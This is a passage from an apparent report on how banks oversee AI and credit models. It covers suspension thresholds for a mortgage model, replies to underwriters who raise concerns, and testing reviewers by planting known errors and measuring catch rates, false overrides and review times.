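Suppose underwriters normally record three doubts a month about applicants on leave. If doubts arrive independently, nine or more would occur by chance in only about 0.4% of months, so nine would be worth testing. But a bank that tracks 50 such themes would get a false alarm roughly every five months. Nine reports from one underwriter would also be weaker evidence than nine from different branches.

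The validators need a threshold at which the bank stops using the model, at least for the affected group. Commonwealth Bank set early-warning triggers and firmer limits for some operational and compliance risks, and the 2011 American guidance told banks to stop using a seriously deficient model or to restrict it tightly. Neither provides a number for a mortgage model, so the bank has to choose one.

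The model predicts 28 defaults among the 400 past borrowers on leave to whom it gave a 7% risk. If that risk is accurate, the actual number would usually fall between about 18 and 38. The bank could issue a warning if the number falls outside that range, and suspend the model for this group if there are fewer than 13 defaults or more than 43. If 60 such applicants arrive each month and a manual review takes 45 minutes, a suspension would require 45 hours of staff time a month, which the bank should arrange beforehand.

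An institution should also fix the threshold before anyone knows the result, and let only people outside the business unit change it. Credit Suisse raised its limits for Archegos after Archegos had exceeded them.

Finally, somebody tells the underwriter what happened to her report. This step has the least precedent. Earnest's settlement requires a process for responding to employees' concerns about bias, but it does not quite guarantee each employee a reply. An underwriter who hears nothing may conclude that nobody read her report. If the validators reject her concern, she should learn why, which may help her write a better report next time.

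If a bank or insurer accepts a staff member's challenge, it should wait to reply until somebody has checked the fix. Commonwealth Bank's standard requires the business to confirm that a fix works before closing an issue and to watch for the problem to return, two steps that would have helped Wells Fargo's borrowers.

### Which programmes have results

None of these programmes comes with a count of the wrong outputs that staff caught before and after it.

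| Programme | What is on record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | Completed recommendations, an outside reviewer's tests and observations, staff surveys | Any measure of errors in models |
| Dutch supervision | Patterns at 19 banks, interviews by outside researchers | A comparison with similar banks that DNB did not examine |
| Commerzbank's AI training | Types of training, an indicator for education | Results, and even attendance |
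| KfW's AI training | Guidelines, checklists and a training role | Results, and even attendance |

Commonwealth Bank has the best evidence of the four, although it concerns how people behaved in meetings and handled problems. Course attendance figures would add little to what the other two banks report, because a handler can attend a course and still miss a false invoice.

### Planting errors and counting what people catch

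A bank can test its reviewers by putting known errors among their cases. It should use the kinds of mistakes its software actually makes, such as a summary that reports parental leave as a resignation. Past files with known outcomes work best, because the bank also needs cases where it knows the output was right. Reviewers should know that tests take place but not which files are tests, and the software must stop every test decision from reaching a customer.

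Suppose reviewers catch 120 of 200 planted errors, a catch rate of 60%. The standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 200, or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the catch rate, from about 53% to 67%. This calculation treats the 200 results as independent. If some reviewers are much better than others, or everyone misses one type of error, the true uncertainty is larger.

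After a course, the reviewers catch 140 of another 200 planted errors, an improvement of ten percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one point to 19, so the course may have achieved very little. The bank would need about 350 planted errors in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a real ten-point improvement.

These figures are for a team. If each of ten reviewers sees 20 of the errors, a reviewer who catches 12 could plausibly have a true catch rate between about 40% and 80%. Using that result in her appraisal would be unfair and would encourage reviewers to warn each other about the tests.

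The catch rate means little without the false overrides. Suppose the first test also included 1,800 correct outputs, and a different course simply told staff to trust the software less:

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught, out of 200 | 120 (60%) | 150 (75%) |
| Correct outputs overridden, out of 1,800 | 90 (5%) | 216 (12%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.90 | 1.85 |

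After the course, the reviewers were more suspicious but no better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. The course looks like a success only if the first row is read alone.

The extra suspicion saves money only if errors are common enough. At the earlier costs for recommended approvals, £5,000 for a missed error and £1,000 for a false override, the reviewers would gain the bank £24,000 more on the test files than before the course. But 10% of the test files contained an error. If the real model is wrong only 2% of the time, the same change would cost the bank about £54,000 per 1,000 loans. A bank should therefore recalculate the result at its real error rate before it sends everyone on the course. Reviewers may also look less carefully when errors are rare, in which case the test overstates how many errors they would catch at work.

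Review time is easier to measure, since most software already records when somebody opens and closes a file. A very short time is strong evidence of an inadequate review, as the 1.2 seconds at Cigna suggest, but a long time is hard to interpret because the reviewer may have been doing something else while the file was open. The bank could compare review times with results on the planted errors to find how quickly staff can work before they start to miss things, and set workloads accordingly. It should not make that time a target, because staff will leave files open to meet it.

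For the escalation route, the bank should measure how long doubts stay open, including those not yet closed. Suppose staff report 100 doubts, and managers close 70 in a median of six days but leave 30 open after two months. A report on closed cases alone would show only that median and omit the 30 doubts that matter most. Managers can also lower the median by closing doubts without resolving them, so the bank should count how many it has to reopen.

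A bank could test whether a training programme caused an improvement by introducing it first in half its branches, chosen at random, and planting the same errors in the AI outputs at every branch. If the share of errors that staff catch rises equally in both groups, the cause is probably something else, such as a new version of the software. The other branches would get the training a few months later if it proved worthwhile.
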